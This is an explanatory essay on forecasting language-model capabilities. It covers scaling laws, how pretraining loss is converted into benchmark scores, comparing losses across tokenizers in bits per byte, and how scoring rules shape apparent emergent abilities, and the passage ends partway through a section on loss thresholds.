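# Translating Pretraining Loss into Benchmark Performance, and the Error This Adds to AI Capability Forecasts

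## From training compute to benchmark scores

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. Developers make one mainly through pretraining, in which they run a very large body of text through the network and adjust its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, so that it gets better at predicting the next piece of text. Its pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts text that was not in its training data. Since about 2020, researchers have been able to estimate this loss before a model is built, from the amount of computation ("compute") that the developer plans to use. But most people outside the field want to know whether the model will pass an exam, write working software or take over part of somebody's job, not what its loss will be. Many forecasts of AI ability therefore translate a predicted loss into a predicted test score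 or level of human performance, and researchers disagree about how much error this adds.

### Cross-entropy loss

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. An English word averages roughly 1.4 tokens. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and these probabilities sum to 1. The loss at that position, measured in nats, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the token that came next.

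Suppose the held-out text contains the sentence "The ferry leaves at noon", and the model gives "leaves" a probability of 0.1, "at" 0.5 and "noon" 0.05. The losses are the negative natural logs of these probabilities, which are 2.30, 0.69 and 3.00 nats, and their average is 2.0. The cross-entropy loss is this average taken over a large held-out text (the validation set), and lower is better. A loss of 2.0 nats means that the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to the true next tokens is about one in seven. No model can reach zero on real text, because more than one token can often come next, as "dawn" could have in place of "noon".

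### The scaling law

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters and fitted a single formula to their final losses:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss, which L approaches as N and D grow without limit. It should correspond to the entropy of natural text, the unpredictability that would remain even for an ideal model. The reducible loss is the sum of A/N^α, the penalty for a model of finite size, and B/D^β, the penalty for training on a finite amount of text. A and B set the size of these penalties, and α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. Training takes about 6ND floating-point operations (FLOP), so a forecaster who knows the compute budget can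 look for the N and D that minimize loss within it, and so express loss as a function of compute alone.

The formula's constants are not fully settled. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original data points from the colours of a published figure, refitted the formula and got different values. The table applies both sets of constants to Chinchilla, the model that Hoffmann's group built to test its law (70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens). It then applies the refitted constants to a model with ten times the compute, with the increase shared equally between size and data.

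| Constants and model | E | Size term | Data term | Predicted loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, Chinchilla | 1.693 | 0.085 | 0.142 | 1.921 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, Chinchilla | 1.817 | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.974 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, ten times the compute | 1.817 | 0.055 | 0.049 | 1.921 |

The two fits differ by less than 3% in total loss, but that gap is as large as the whole gain from a tenfold increase in compute, and their estimates of reducible loss differ by almost a third. Most of the disagreement arose because the optimiser in the original fit stopped too early, as one of that fit's lead authors has since confirmed. The disagreement therefore overstates the uncertainty in a careful fit. Besiroglu and colleagues still report a standard error of 0.03 nats on E alone, though errors in the five constants will partly offset one another close to the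 fitted data.

### Benchmark scores and the chance level

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, and a model's score is the share it gets right. The score means little without the chance level, which is the score that guessing would give. Chance is 25% on a test with four options per question, 50% on a yes-or-no test, and close to 0% when the model must write out a number. To compare tests, forecasters often normalise scores by subtracting the chance level and dividing by the difference between chance and the highest attainable score. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a four-option test covering 57 subjects. If the highest attainable score is 100%, its normalised score is (67.5 − 25)/75, or about 57%.

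Chinchilla also shows that a small change in loss can accompany a large change in benchmark score. It was trained with the same compute budget as an earlier model, Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters but only 300 billion training tokens, and it beat Gopher on MMLU by more than seven points. The refitted formula gives a loss of 2.000 for Gopher and 1.974 for Chinchilla. Some of the seven points may come from other differences between the two training runs. But if loss accounts for most of them, an error of 0.026 nats (1.3%) in a loss forecast would put the MMLU forecast off by several points.

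### Why forecasts pass through loss

The usual forecast runs from compute to loss, from loss to a benchmark score, and from the score to what the model can do in the world. Getting from compute to score with two separate fits is called two-step prediction. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) describes this as the traditional approach and notes that the constants fitted for one model and benchmark do not carry over to others. Some forecasters replace the loss on general text with a task loss, measured only on the correct answers to the benchmark's own questions. Forecasters rely mostly on judgement for the last step, from score to usefulness or danger.

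The main reason to predict loss first, even though compute and scores are both known for many models, is that loss is easier to extrapolate. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that loss fell as a power law in model size, data and compute, with some trends holding over more than seven orders of magnitude. A power law is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes, which makes it easy to extend. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) cautions that the slope varies between experimental regimes, so the law is a local empirical model and not a universal theorem. Scores are much harder to extrapolate. On some tasks, scores stay near chance as models get larger and then climb steeply, a pattern known as emergence, and forecasters cannot tell from the flat part of the curve where the climb will begin.

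Loss also makes it easier to compare models with different training histories. The same compute can train a large network on little text or a small one on much more, and the two will perform differently. In several studies, though, models that reached the same loss through different training tended to get the same scores. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) reports that average accuracy on five benchmarks followed a single curve against validation loss, across runs with several model sizes and several ways of stretching a limited supply of data. Where this holds, a forecaster can predict scores from the loss without knowing how the model was trained.

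### How the translation became a problem

Kaplan's group recognized this difficulty from the start, writing in their closing discussion that it would be important to find out whether further improvement in loss carries over to language tasks. They warned that smooth change in an overall measure can hide qualitative changes, just as steady economic growth does not reveal the particular technologies behind it.

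Finnveden's *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (2020), a forum post published later that year, was the first sustained attempt to translate loss into benchmark scores. It used OpenAI's published results for GPT-3 and seven smaller models of the same design. All eight had trained on 300 billion tokens, far more than an efficient use of compute would have given the small ones. This raised the small models' scores, so Lukas Finnveden could not simply extrapolate from model size. Instead, he sorted the benchmarks into 11 categories, normalised each between chance and an estimated maximum, and plotted the scores against the logarithm of validation loss. He then used Kaplan's laws to work out how much compute a lower loss would require. His maxima were rough. He assumed a ceiling about 5% above the human score where one existed, and guessed for translation benchmarks.

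Finnveden was surprised that most categories rose along fairly straight lines and at similar rates, given how different the tasks were. The exceptions were arithmetic, unscrambling the letters of words, and ANLI, a set of questions people had written to fool language models. On arithmetic and unscrambling, the smaller models made no progress and the larger ones improved fast. Finnveden fitted both straight lines and S-shaped curves to the other categories. He expected the lines to be too optimistic above 90% and thought the S-curves were more likely to underestimate performance, but he had too few points to tell where a curve would bend. Under both fits, near-perfect scores would require at least three orders of magnitude more compute.

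The post's forecast has lasted less well than a condition it states openly. The procedure works only if loss is a good proxy for task performance. It fails if small models trained on a lot of data are systematically better or worse at tasks than large models trained on little data with the same loss. Finnveden was willing to assume that they are not, and hoped that deviations on single benchmarks would average out. He also would not have been much impressed by a high score on any one benchmark, because models often do well on benchmarks early by using statistical regularities that the benchmark makers overlooked. He has since checked the extrapolations twice, first against PaLM and then against PaLM-2 and GPT-4.

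Later work tested this assumption. Researchers catalogued emergent abilities in 2022, and a year later others argued that many of the jumps in score came from the choice of metric. In 2024, researchers proposed that scores become predictable once loss drops below a threshold, or when averaged over dozens of tasks. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, took loss prediction to be well established, unlike the prediction of specific abilities, and asked what goes wrong between the two. The dispute is still open. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 of 46 tasks, while *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) forecast an aggregate score of 0.384 for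 a held-out model that then scored 0.387.

### The weakest-link claim

A 2% error in loss is not comparable to a 2% error in benchmark score. Testing whether translating loss into score adds more error than predicting loss from compute therefore requires expressing both errors in points of score.

Take a model that played no part in the fitting. Let L be its measured loss and S its measured score, let L* be the loss that the scaling law gave for it, and let g be the fitted curve from loss to score. The forecast was g(L*), and its error splits into two parts:

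S − g(L*) = [S − g(L)] + [g(L) − g(L*)]

The translation error, S − g(L), is the error that remains even when the forecaster uses the true loss. The other term, g(L) − g(L*), is the error in the loss forecast after the curve has converted it into points. The weakest-link claim is that the translation error has the larger root-mean-square over a stated set of benchmarks and held-out models, at a stated distance of extrapolation. Because the claim is about the ratio of the two errors, it can hold for a forecast that is accurate to within a point and fail for a very inaccurate one whose error comes almost entirely from the loss forecast.

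The most direct way to test whether most of the forecast error comes from translating loss into benchmark scores is to make each forecast twice, once with the predicted loss and once with the measured loss. If the error stays about the same with the measured loss, translation is the main source of error for those tasks. If most of the error disappears, it came from predicting the loss. The accuracy of the final forecast alone can't distinguish the two, because the errors may have opposite signs and cancel. Some of the apparent translation error is also sampling noise. On a benchmark of 1,000 questions, the score of a model that gets half of them right has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points.

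When the curve from loss to accuracy is steep, this method attributes the resulting benchmark error to the loss forecast. If a loss difference of a few hundredths of a nat corresponds to several benchmark points, as it may have between Gopher and Chinchilla, the benchmark forecast can be poor even when the curve is exactly right. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) reports such a case in a series of ten models. The curve fitted well, but once enough models were held out, the fit from compute to loss became inaccurate, and small errors in loss became large errors in accuracy. This is evidence against the claim, though it comes from only one series of models with a single training run at each compute budget.

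Which step adds more error also depends on how far the forecast extrapolates. Li and Maddison (2026), in *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System*, found that the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues performed about as well as their own more elaborate model up to about 20 times the compute of the largest run in the fit, but got worse quickly from 100 times onwards. The translation from loss to benchmark score may therefore add more error than the loss forecast when a developer extrapolates a short way to the next training run, and less when someone uses the same curve to forecast many years ahead. The balance also depends on whether the target is an aggregate score or a single task. Back-tests in Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance* showed that aggregate scores were moderately predictable from compute scaling and individual tasks less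 so, as one would expect if translation errors on separate tasks partly average out. Averaging does little to reduce an error in the loss forecast, because that error affects every task at once.

The same calculation can't be done for the last link, from scores to real-world ability, because there is no agreed measurement to replace S. Some forecasters skip benchmarks and go directly from loss to a human standard. Epoch AI's *Direct approach*, for example, uses loss to estimate how much text a judge would need to tell a model's writing from a person's.

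## Choosing a loss that can be compared between models

A forecaster needs models at many different losses to draw a curve from loss to score, and few developers release enough models to cover the range alone. A forecaster who pools models from several developers cannot use the losses as published, because developers measure loss in different units and on different texts, and some of the most important developers publish no loss at all.

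### Why published losses do not line up

Loss is measured per token, but developers split text into tokens differently. A tokenizer, the program that does the splitting, usually cuts the same text into fewer, longer tokens when it has a larger vocabulary. A longer token is harder to predict because it covers more of the text. A developer that enlarges its vocabulary will therefore tend to see a higher loss per token, even if its model predicts the text just as well as before.

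Developers also measure loss on different text. They often report it on a held-out slice of their own training mixture, which may combine web pages, books, scientific papers and source code in any proportion. Code tends to be easier to predict than prose because it is full of fixed syntax and repeated names, so a developer that adds code to its mixture can report a lower loss without having built a better model of English. In their 2025 paper on downstream tasks, Lourie and colleagues give this difference between pretraining distributions as the reason for choosing a common validation set.

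Developers of the leading commercial models seldom publish a pretraining loss, and outsiders generally cannot compute one. The calculation needs the probability that the model gave to every token of a text, but a commercial interface normally returns only the finished text or the probabilities of a few likely tokens. Finnveden could use the losses OpenAI had published for GPT-3. To estimate the loss of a current frontier model, a forecaster must guess its training compute and put the guess into another group's scaling law. The estimated loss is then itself a forecast, and without a measured loss nobody can separate the error in that forecast from the error in translating it into benchmark performance.

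### Bits per byte

The unit is the easiest of these problems to fix. Computers store text as bytes, one for each unaccented English letter, and the number of bytes in a text does not depend on who tokenizes it. *Byte Language Models* (2026) gives the usual conversion:

bits per byte = (T/B) × (L/ln 2)

L is the loss in nats per token, and T and B are the numbers of tokens and bytes in the validation text. Dividing by ln 2 (about 0.693) converts nats to bits, and multiplying by T/B converts the loss per token to a loss per byte.

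Suppose one model has a published loss of 2.0 nats per token, and its tokenizer averages 4.5 bytes per token. That is 2.89 bits per token, or 0.64 bits per byte. A second model has a published loss of 1.8 nats per token, but its tokenizer averages only 3.8 bytes per token. That is 2.60 bits per token, or 0.68 bits per byte. The second model predicts text worse despite its lower published loss, because encoding the same text with it takes about 7% more bits.

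The same conversion works on a whole scaling law. If the number of bytes per token is constant, the conversion multiplies E, A and B by the same factor and leaves the exponents unchanged, so percentage differences between models stay the same. These differences are small enough that a slight error in bytes per token can exceed them. The gap in fitted loss between Gopher and Chinchilla was 1.3%, while assuming 4.4 bytes per token for a tokenizer that averages 4.5 gives an error of 2.3%. The ratio also changes with the text, because a tokenizer built mainly from English prose will break Turkish or program code into shorter pieces. The forecaster therefore has to count tokens and bytes on the validation text itself instead of taking the ratio from a developer's documentation.

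Bits per byte depends on the tokenizer, although many researchers call it tokenizer-independent. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (2026) collects and disputes such statements. The tokenizer affects both the number of tokens per byte and the model's loss, in bits, on each token. For example, a model that has learned nothing and gives every token the same probability scores about 3.5 bits per byte with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and 4.5 bytes per token. With a vocabulary of the 256 possible bytes, it scores exactly 8. The whole difference comes from the tokenizer.

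I doubt this matters much for forecasting, because the tokenizer is part of the system whose ability we are forecasting and it is reasonable to include its contribution.

The tokenizer matters more for judging whether one network has learned more than another. The formula also slightly overstates the loss, because a model gives some probability to other ways of splitting the same string and the formula counts only the tokenizer's split.

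Loss per byte also depends on the script in which a language is written. UTF-8, the standard encoding, stores an English letter in one byte, a Cyrillic letter in two and most Chinese characters in three. Loss per byte on Chinese text therefore cannot be compared directly with loss per byte on English text, and the average over a multilingual validation set depends on its mix of scripts.

A figure labelled "bits per byte" may measure something else. *TokSuite* (2025), which compares models with different tokenizers, reports that all of them converged to similar bits per byte and attributes their differences in benchmark performance and robustness to the tokenizers. But its appendix describes the measure as cross-entropy divided by the logarithm of the vocabulary size, with no count of bytes. That quantity compares a model with uniform guessing over its own vocabulary, so two models can have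 the same value even if one needs more bits to encode the same text. If this description is accurate, *TokSuite* provides weaker evidence than it appears to that models with equal bits per byte can differ in ability.

### Choosing the validation text

Even with a common unit, the forecaster has to run every model on the same text. *Byte Language Models* uses a set of 18,523 documents from the training of OLMo 3, a family of openly released models. The documents include web pages, books, scientific papers, Reddit posts, source code and Wikipedia articles. Anyone with access to a model's probabilities can repeat the measurement. But the result is an average over different kinds of text, and no theory determines how much of each kind to include.

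Lourie and colleagues showed in 2025 that the choice of validation text can change which training corpus looks better. They took models that another group had trained on two corpora: C4, a cleaned collection of web pages, and RedPajama, a broader mixture. They plotted the models' benchmark scores against loss twice, once with C4 as the validation text and once with a collection of code in 100 programming languages. One benchmark was CoQA, which asks a series of conversational questions about a passage. With C4 as the validation text, the RedPajama models reached better CoQA scores sooner as loss fell. With code as the validation text, the C4 models did.

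A likely explanation is that RedPajama includes source code, while C4's filters removed most of it. Suppose a model trained on each corpus scores 40% on CoQA. On C4 text, which is more familiar to the C4 model, its loss might be 2.9 nats, against 3.0 for the RedPajama model. RedPajama then looks better, because its model got the same score at a higher loss. On code, the loss might be 2.5 for the C4 model and 1.5 for the RedPajama model, so C4 now looks better by the same reasoning, although neither model's CoQA score has changed.

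On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a short description, the two groups of models followed the same curve when plotted against loss on C4. They separated when plotted against loss on code, where the C4 models appeared far better than the others at the same loss. Loss on C4 was therefore a suitable common axis for HellaSwag, but not for CoQA.

The reversal is less of a problem for a forecaster who works with a single training corpus, since either validation text can then give a usable curve. When the forecaster fits one curve to models from several corpora, models with the same loss have different scores for a reason the loss doesn't measure, and the difference adds to the translation error.

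### Predicting one loss from another

Where two models have no validation text in common, a researcher can try to predict the loss on one text from the loss on another. Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, found that a simple formula does this well:

L₁ ≈ K × (L₀ − E₀)^κ + E₁

In its first use, the formula relates the losses of two models of the same size trained on the same number of tokens, one from dataset 0 and the other from dataset 1. L₀ and L₁ are their losses, each measured on the kind of data that model trained on, and E₀ and E₁ are the irreducible losses from separate scaling-law fits. Subtracting E₀ from L₀ gives the reducible loss of the model trained on dataset 0. Raising this to the power κ, multiplying by K, and adding E₁ gives the predicted loss of the other model.

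The formula also works for a single model trained on dataset 0 and evaluated on a different text, such as the correct answers to a benchmark. The last term then becomes the loss that an ideal model would have on the new text after unlimited training on dataset 0 alone. This floor can be well above the one for a model trained directly on the new text. For example, a model trained almost entirely on English prose will not become excellent at predicting program code, however large it is.

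Brandfonbrener's group trained 528 models, 88 on each of six datasets, with between 20 million and 1.7 billion parameters. The datasets ranged from pure code to collections with almost no code. The group then trained one 3.3-billion-parameter model per dataset, using about 20 times the largest compute budget in the fit, and the curves extrapolated well to these models. Across pairs of training sets, κ ranged from 0.88 to 1.13 and K from 0.55 to 1.72.

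Kaplan's group had assumed a straight line when it looked at transfer to books and Wikipedia, but even an exponent as close to 1 as 1.13 makes a line inaccurate when extrapolated. A line that reaches the right floor and matches the curve at a reducible loss of 0.4 nats puts the reducible part of the predicted loss 20% too high once the reducible loss has fallen to 0.1 nats. Brandfonbrener and colleagues also report that linear fits extrapolated substantially worse.

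The curves bend most when the two texts have the least in common. The group found that each further reduction in loss on English text brought a smaller reduction in loss on code. It often found the opposite when comparing general text with the answers to benchmark questions, where each further reduction in loss on the text brought a larger one on the answers. The group conjectures that some tasks resemble a rare part of the training data, which a model fits only when it is large or late in training.

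These laws do not make the published figures of closed developers comparable, because fitting the first version requires access to models of matched size and training length on both datasets. With that access, a researcher needs few models on a new dataset. As few as eight gave a substantially better scaling law than fitting those eight alone. Estimates of the loss floor, E₀, are less reliable. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitted scaling laws to independent samples of 128 small runs and got widely varying estimates of irreducible loss, although the laws agreed near the data. An error in E₀ matters little when a model's loss is far above the floor, but a great deal when it is close.

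*LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) found that the relation between one loss and another depends mainly on the pretraining data. Model size, optimisation settings and the tokenizer generally had limited impact, as did even large differences in architecture, such as that between Llama, a transformer, and Mamba, a state-space model. On a graph of one loss against another, changing a model's size or architecture therefore mostly moves it along the same line, while changing its training data moves it to a different one.

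A curve fitted to one developer's small models may therefore hold for that developer's large ones, even after a change of design, but it may fail as soon as the developer changes the data.

### When equal loss means equal ability

If training data determines the relation between losses, it may also determine the relation between loss and scores. The strong form of this idea is that two models trained on the same data to the same loss have the same abilities, however they reached that loss. Four studies from 2026 bear on this idea, and their findings conflict.

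*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* tested the idea on models that all drew on one corpus but used it differently. Some runs repeated the same documents for dozens of passes, and others added up to 16 paraphrases of each document, written by a separate language model. Besides the accuracy curve mentioned earlier, the runs shared a curve for bits per byte on the correct answers to benchmarks of mathematics, trivia and programming. This is more informative than a test with identical data, because the paraphrases changed the style of the text while keeping its source. The curves average over benchmarks, though, so they could hide tasks that depart from the average in opposite directions.

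In a 2026 study, Lourie and colleagues examined tasks individually. They trained thousands of models on a single corpus of educational web pages, randomly sampling the training settings and, in some experiments, the architecture. On each of six multiple-choice tests, the models' scores followed a single curve when plotted against loss in bits per character. This implies that models with the same loss will score similarly on a given test. It does not make scores predictable in advance, because the curves were noisy, differed greatly in shape and did not always rise. The strength of the evidence also depends on the benchmark. Models this small tend to score close to chance on MMLU, and points near chance will fall on one flat line whether or not equal loss generally means similar scores.

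The contrary evidence from language models concerns weight decay, a training setting that shrinks a network's parameters slightly at every step. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) trained otherwise identical models with different amounts of weight decay, then fine-tuned them (trained them further on examples of a particular task). For models with about 1.5 billion parameters and 210 billion training tokens, the loss before fine-tuning was 2.6088 nats with the standard weight decay of 0.1, 2.6208 with 0.3, and 2.7064 with 1.0. The two models with higher losses nevertheless did noticeably better after fine-tuning on reasoning tasks.

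The larger of these gaps is 3.7% of the loss, almost three times the relative gap between Gopher and Chinchilla, and the model with the lower loss did worse. Across the study, lower loss still tended to go with better results. Han and colleagues treat their correlations as suggestive because the samples are small. No group had more than ten models, and this one had four. But a few solid exceptions are enough to refute the claim that equal loss implies equal ability, and they found models with similar losses and different results in several groups.

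In *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, Sagawa and Kojima (2026) trained models to fill in hidden symbols in molecules written as strings. Loss fell steadily with larger models, more data and longer training, but results on 36 tasks of predicting molecular properties did not improve as steadily. Larger models mostly did better, but the gains from more data faded after the first few billion tokens and sometimes reversed. With longer training, results peaked before the model had seen all its data once.

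The decline was clearest when Sagawa and Kojima froze the network and trained only a simple linear predictor on its internal representations. As training continued, lower loss went with worse results on 26 of the 36 tasks. The models' loss on the test molecules also kept falling, so unfamiliar molecules do not explain the decline. A larger network and a longer run both lower the loss but affect the results differently, so loss alone cannot determine the results here.

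| Study | Size of models | What varied | How researchers obtained the scores | One curve? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* | 14 million to 600 million | Size, repetition, paraphrases | Directly from the pretrained model | Yes, on averages |
| Lourie and colleagues (2026) | 4 million to 268 million | Size, training length, settings, architecture | Directly from the pretrained model | Yes, with noise |
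| Han and colleagues | 0.5 billion to 4 billion | Weight decay | After fine-tuning | No |
| Sagawa and Kojima | 0.06 million to 204 million | Size, amount of data, training length | After fine-tuning, or with a linear predictor | No |

The clearest difference between the cases is further training. Both studies that found one curve scored the pretrained model directly, while both that found exceptions did some further training before scoring. Loss measures how well a network currently predicts text, and there is no strong reason to expect it to also measure how readily the network learns something else. Lourie and colleagues' random search in 2026 varied weight decay too, between 0.0001 and 1, and their directly measured scores still followed common curves. That fits the idea that further training explains the exceptions, though Han's models were larger and some had trained for much longer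 in proportion to their size. Plotting the same models' scores against loss both before and after fine-tuning would be a cleaner test. The distinction matters a lot in practice because developers fine-tune nearly every model they release and often apply reinforcement learning as well.

Chemical models also differ from language models in what they are trained to predict. The answer to a benchmark question is text, and a language model assigns it a probability as it does to any other text. A molecule's string, however, does not include the property the chemist wants to know. Better prediction of the string can help a model predict the property, but the training objective does not require this. The chemical results are therefore a reason for caution about using loss as a general measure of useful knowledge, but they are weaker evidence about ordinary benchmarks.

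Using the same training and validation data is not enough to make results comparable if the benchmark setup changes. In 2025, Lourie and colleagues compared two earlier projects that had both trained models on C4 and tested them on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. Both projects measured loss on the same validation text, but scores rose steadily as loss fell in one project and went up and down in the other. The projects differed in several details, including the number of answer choices per question.

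The evidence therefore supports only a narrow claim, that models with equal loss have similar scores when they share a source of training data and researchers measure loss on the same text, give the same test in the same way, and test the models before any further training. Even then, the direct evidence in these studies covers only models of up to 600 million parameters, far smaller than those in most forecasts.

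### General loss or task loss

A two-step forecast can use either the loss on general text or the task loss. General loss is more convenient because one scaling law works for every benchmark and a large validation text keeps sampling noise low. But the curve from general loss to score depends on the training mixture. If a developer includes much more mathematics in the training data for the large model being forecast than for the small models used to fit the curve, scores on mathematics may rise much faster than expected from general loss.

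Task loss reflects some of that change, because extra training on mathematics should also lower the loss on correct answers to mathematical questions. It can also show progress before the benchmark score does. Brandfonbrener and colleagues found that it changed smoothly and was more stable than accuracy on single tasks. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* used it for benchmarks on which its small models answered almost at random. Task loss must also be converted to bits per byte when comparing models with different tokenizers, because the tokenizers split the answers differently.

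Using task loss makes the first step of the forecast, from compute to loss, harder. Each benchmark needs its own fit, based on far less text than a general validation set provides, and the fit can be more strongly curved. Switching to task loss may therefore reduce the translation error but increase the error in the loss forecast. Forecasters would need to measure whether the total error falls.

General loss on a fixed text is probably sufficient for a developer about to train a larger model on the same data. Task loss is better when the training mixture changes or the models come from several developers, but the forecaster needs certain probabilities to compute it, and outsiders cannot obtain these for most closed models.

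## Choosing the score to predict, and why abilities can seem to appear suddenly

After choosing a loss, the forecaster has to choose a score to translate it into. The same model answers can produce a curve that rises steadily with scale or one that stays flat and then rises sharply, depending on how the benchmark awards points. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and concluded that nobody could predict such abilities simply by extrapolating from smaller models. Researchers have argued ever since about whether the jumps come from the models or from the scoring rules. A forecaster can in principle calculate a jump in advance if it comes from the scoring rule, but that may be impossible if it comes from the model.

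### When every token must be right

Many benchmarks use exact match, which gives a point only if the model's answer is identical to the reference answer. Suppose the answer is 20 tokens long and the model gets each token right with probability p, provided it got the earlier ones right. The chance of a correct answer is then p²⁰.

| Accuracy per token | Loss per token (nats) | Expected wrong tokens out of 20 | Exact-match score |
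|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.357 | 6.0 | 0.08% |
| 0.80 | 0.223 | 4.0 | 1.2% |
| 0.90 | 0.105 | 2.0 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 0.051 | 1.0 | 36% |
| 0.98 | 0.020 | 0.4 | 67% |

Going from 0.70 to 0.80 per token adds about one point to the score, while going from 0.90 to 0.98 adds 55. On a test of 200 questions, the model in the top row would probably score zero, so an observer would conclude it could not do the task at all.

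*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that most reported emergence comes from the choice of score. If the loss per token falls as a power law in model size, the probability of a correct token rises smoothly. The probability of getting every token right is roughly that probability raised to the power of the answer's length, which produces a curve much like the published examples of emergence. The curve looks sharper when the test is too small to distinguish a very low score from zero, or when there are few large models to fill in the steep part.

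They tested this on arithmetic, the best-known example, using four models from OpenAI's GPT-3 family. The models multiplied pairs of two-digit numbers and added pairs of four-digit numbers. Under exact match, accuracy on answers of four or five digits jumped at the largest sizes. When they scored the same outputs by token edit distance, which counts how many tokens must change to correct an answer, performance improved smoothly with size. Four models are too few to establish the shape of a curve. In a more convincing check, they kept exact match but generated many more test questions, and found that even the smallest model scored above chance.

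They also looked at BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks where researchers had reported many emergent abilities. Two scoring rules, exact match and a point for the correct multiple-choice option, accounted for over 92% of the reported cases. This count would mean more alongside the share of all tasks that used these rules, since rules used on most tasks would account for most of the reported cases whatever the cause. The group also re-scored tasks on which LaMDA, a family of Google models, had shown jumps under multiple-choice scoring, and the jumps disappeared under the Brier score. This score is the squared difference between the model's probabilities and the correct answer, so lower is better.

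If this explanation is right for a task, the forecaster can predict the loss on the answers and calculate the exact-match score from it, but the calculation magnifies errors in the predicted loss. An error of 0.01 nats per token changes the predicted score by about a fifth when answers are 20 tokens long, and by a factor of about seven when they are 200 tokens long. The forecaster also needs the loss on each question, because using the average can give a very inaccurate score. Suppose answers are 20 tokens long, and a model gets every token right on half the questions and 80% of tokens right on the others. Its average accuracy per token is 0.90, which implies a score of 12%, but its actual score is 51%.

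### From the probability of an answer to right or wrong

Multiple-choice questions often have answers of only a word or a letter, so answer length can't explain jumps in their scores. In a 2024 paper, Schaeffer and colleagues traced how researchers compute a multiple-choice score, using 12 benchmarks and five families of openly released models with up to 13 billion parameters.

The computation starts from the log probability that the model gives to the correct option, out of everything it could have written. The task loss is the negative of this log probability, averaged over questions. For each question, the researcher exponentiates the log probability to get an ordinary probability, then divides it by the total probability of all the listed options to get the correct option's share. The model gets a point if the correct option has the largest share. The table applies these steps to an invented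 question with four options.

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct option | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Probabilities of the wrong options | 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.10, 0.02, 0.02 |
| Log probability of the correct option | −3.91 | −2.81 |
| Correct option's share of the listed options | 40% | 30% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.48 | 0.76 |
| Points | 1 | 0 |

The large model is three times as likely as the small one to write the correct answer, but it loses the point because it is ten times as likely to write a particular wrong answer. If the question asks for the capital of Australia, for example, the large model may have learned that the answer is probably an Australian city but still favour Sydney over Canberra.

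To measure how much each step matters, the group correlated each question's score with training compute across the models in a family. On ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, about 90% of questions had a rank correlation above 0.75 when the score was the log probability of the correct option. Converting log probabilities to probabilities doesn't change the ranks, so this figure stays the same. When the probability of the correct option was divided by the total for all the listed options, only about 40% of questions had a correlation that high. Using the Brier score made little further difference, but scoring each answer as simply right or wrong weakened the correlations considerably more.

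The group found the same ordering of metrics, from log probability down to accuracy, in most of the combinations of benchmark, model family and summary statistic it checked. The ordering held in at least 82% of combinations with Pearson correlations, 86% with Spearman and 90% with Kendall.

Part of the final drop occurs because the score on a single question takes only two values, which limits its rank correlation with compute. Even if every model below some size gets the question wrong and every larger model gets it right, the correlation cannot exceed about 0.87, and it falls below 0.75 if the change comes very early or very late in the series. This limit does not affect the larger drop from 90% to 40%, which occurs before anyone marks the answers right or wrong.

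That drop occurs because the share also depends on the wrong options. The group found that as compute increased, the probabilities of correct and wrong options tended to rise together, but very loosely. Among questions with the same probability on the correct option, the probability on the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude. Averaging over the benchmark does not solve the problem, because whether a model gets a question right depends on that question's most probable wrong option, which is hard to infer from the average probability of wrong options.

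Schaeffer and colleagues therefore propose predicting the probability of every option on every question, but they leave open whether such predictions would be accurate enough. Their 2024 study did not forecast any held-out models, and it covers only tests in which researchers compare the probabilities of listed options, not those in which a model writes its own answer. The researchers who built the ladder models, a series of small models for forecasting larger ones, have tested a simpler version of the proposal that uses a loss over all the answer options.

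The group's 2023 paper had offered the Brier score as a way to make emergence disappear, but this study found that using the Brier score does not restore the relation with compute.

### Thresholds in the loss

Du, Zeng and colleagues found jumps that remained under continuous metrics in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024). They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text, and tested checkpoints (copies saved during training) on 12 benchmarks. On eight benchmarks, scores improved from the start. On the other four, scores stayed at chance until the pretraining loss had fallen to about 2.2 nats per token, then climbed. These four were MMLU, C-Eval (a similar Chinese test), GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and a Chinese translation of GSM8K. The threshold was about the same for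 all three model sizes.

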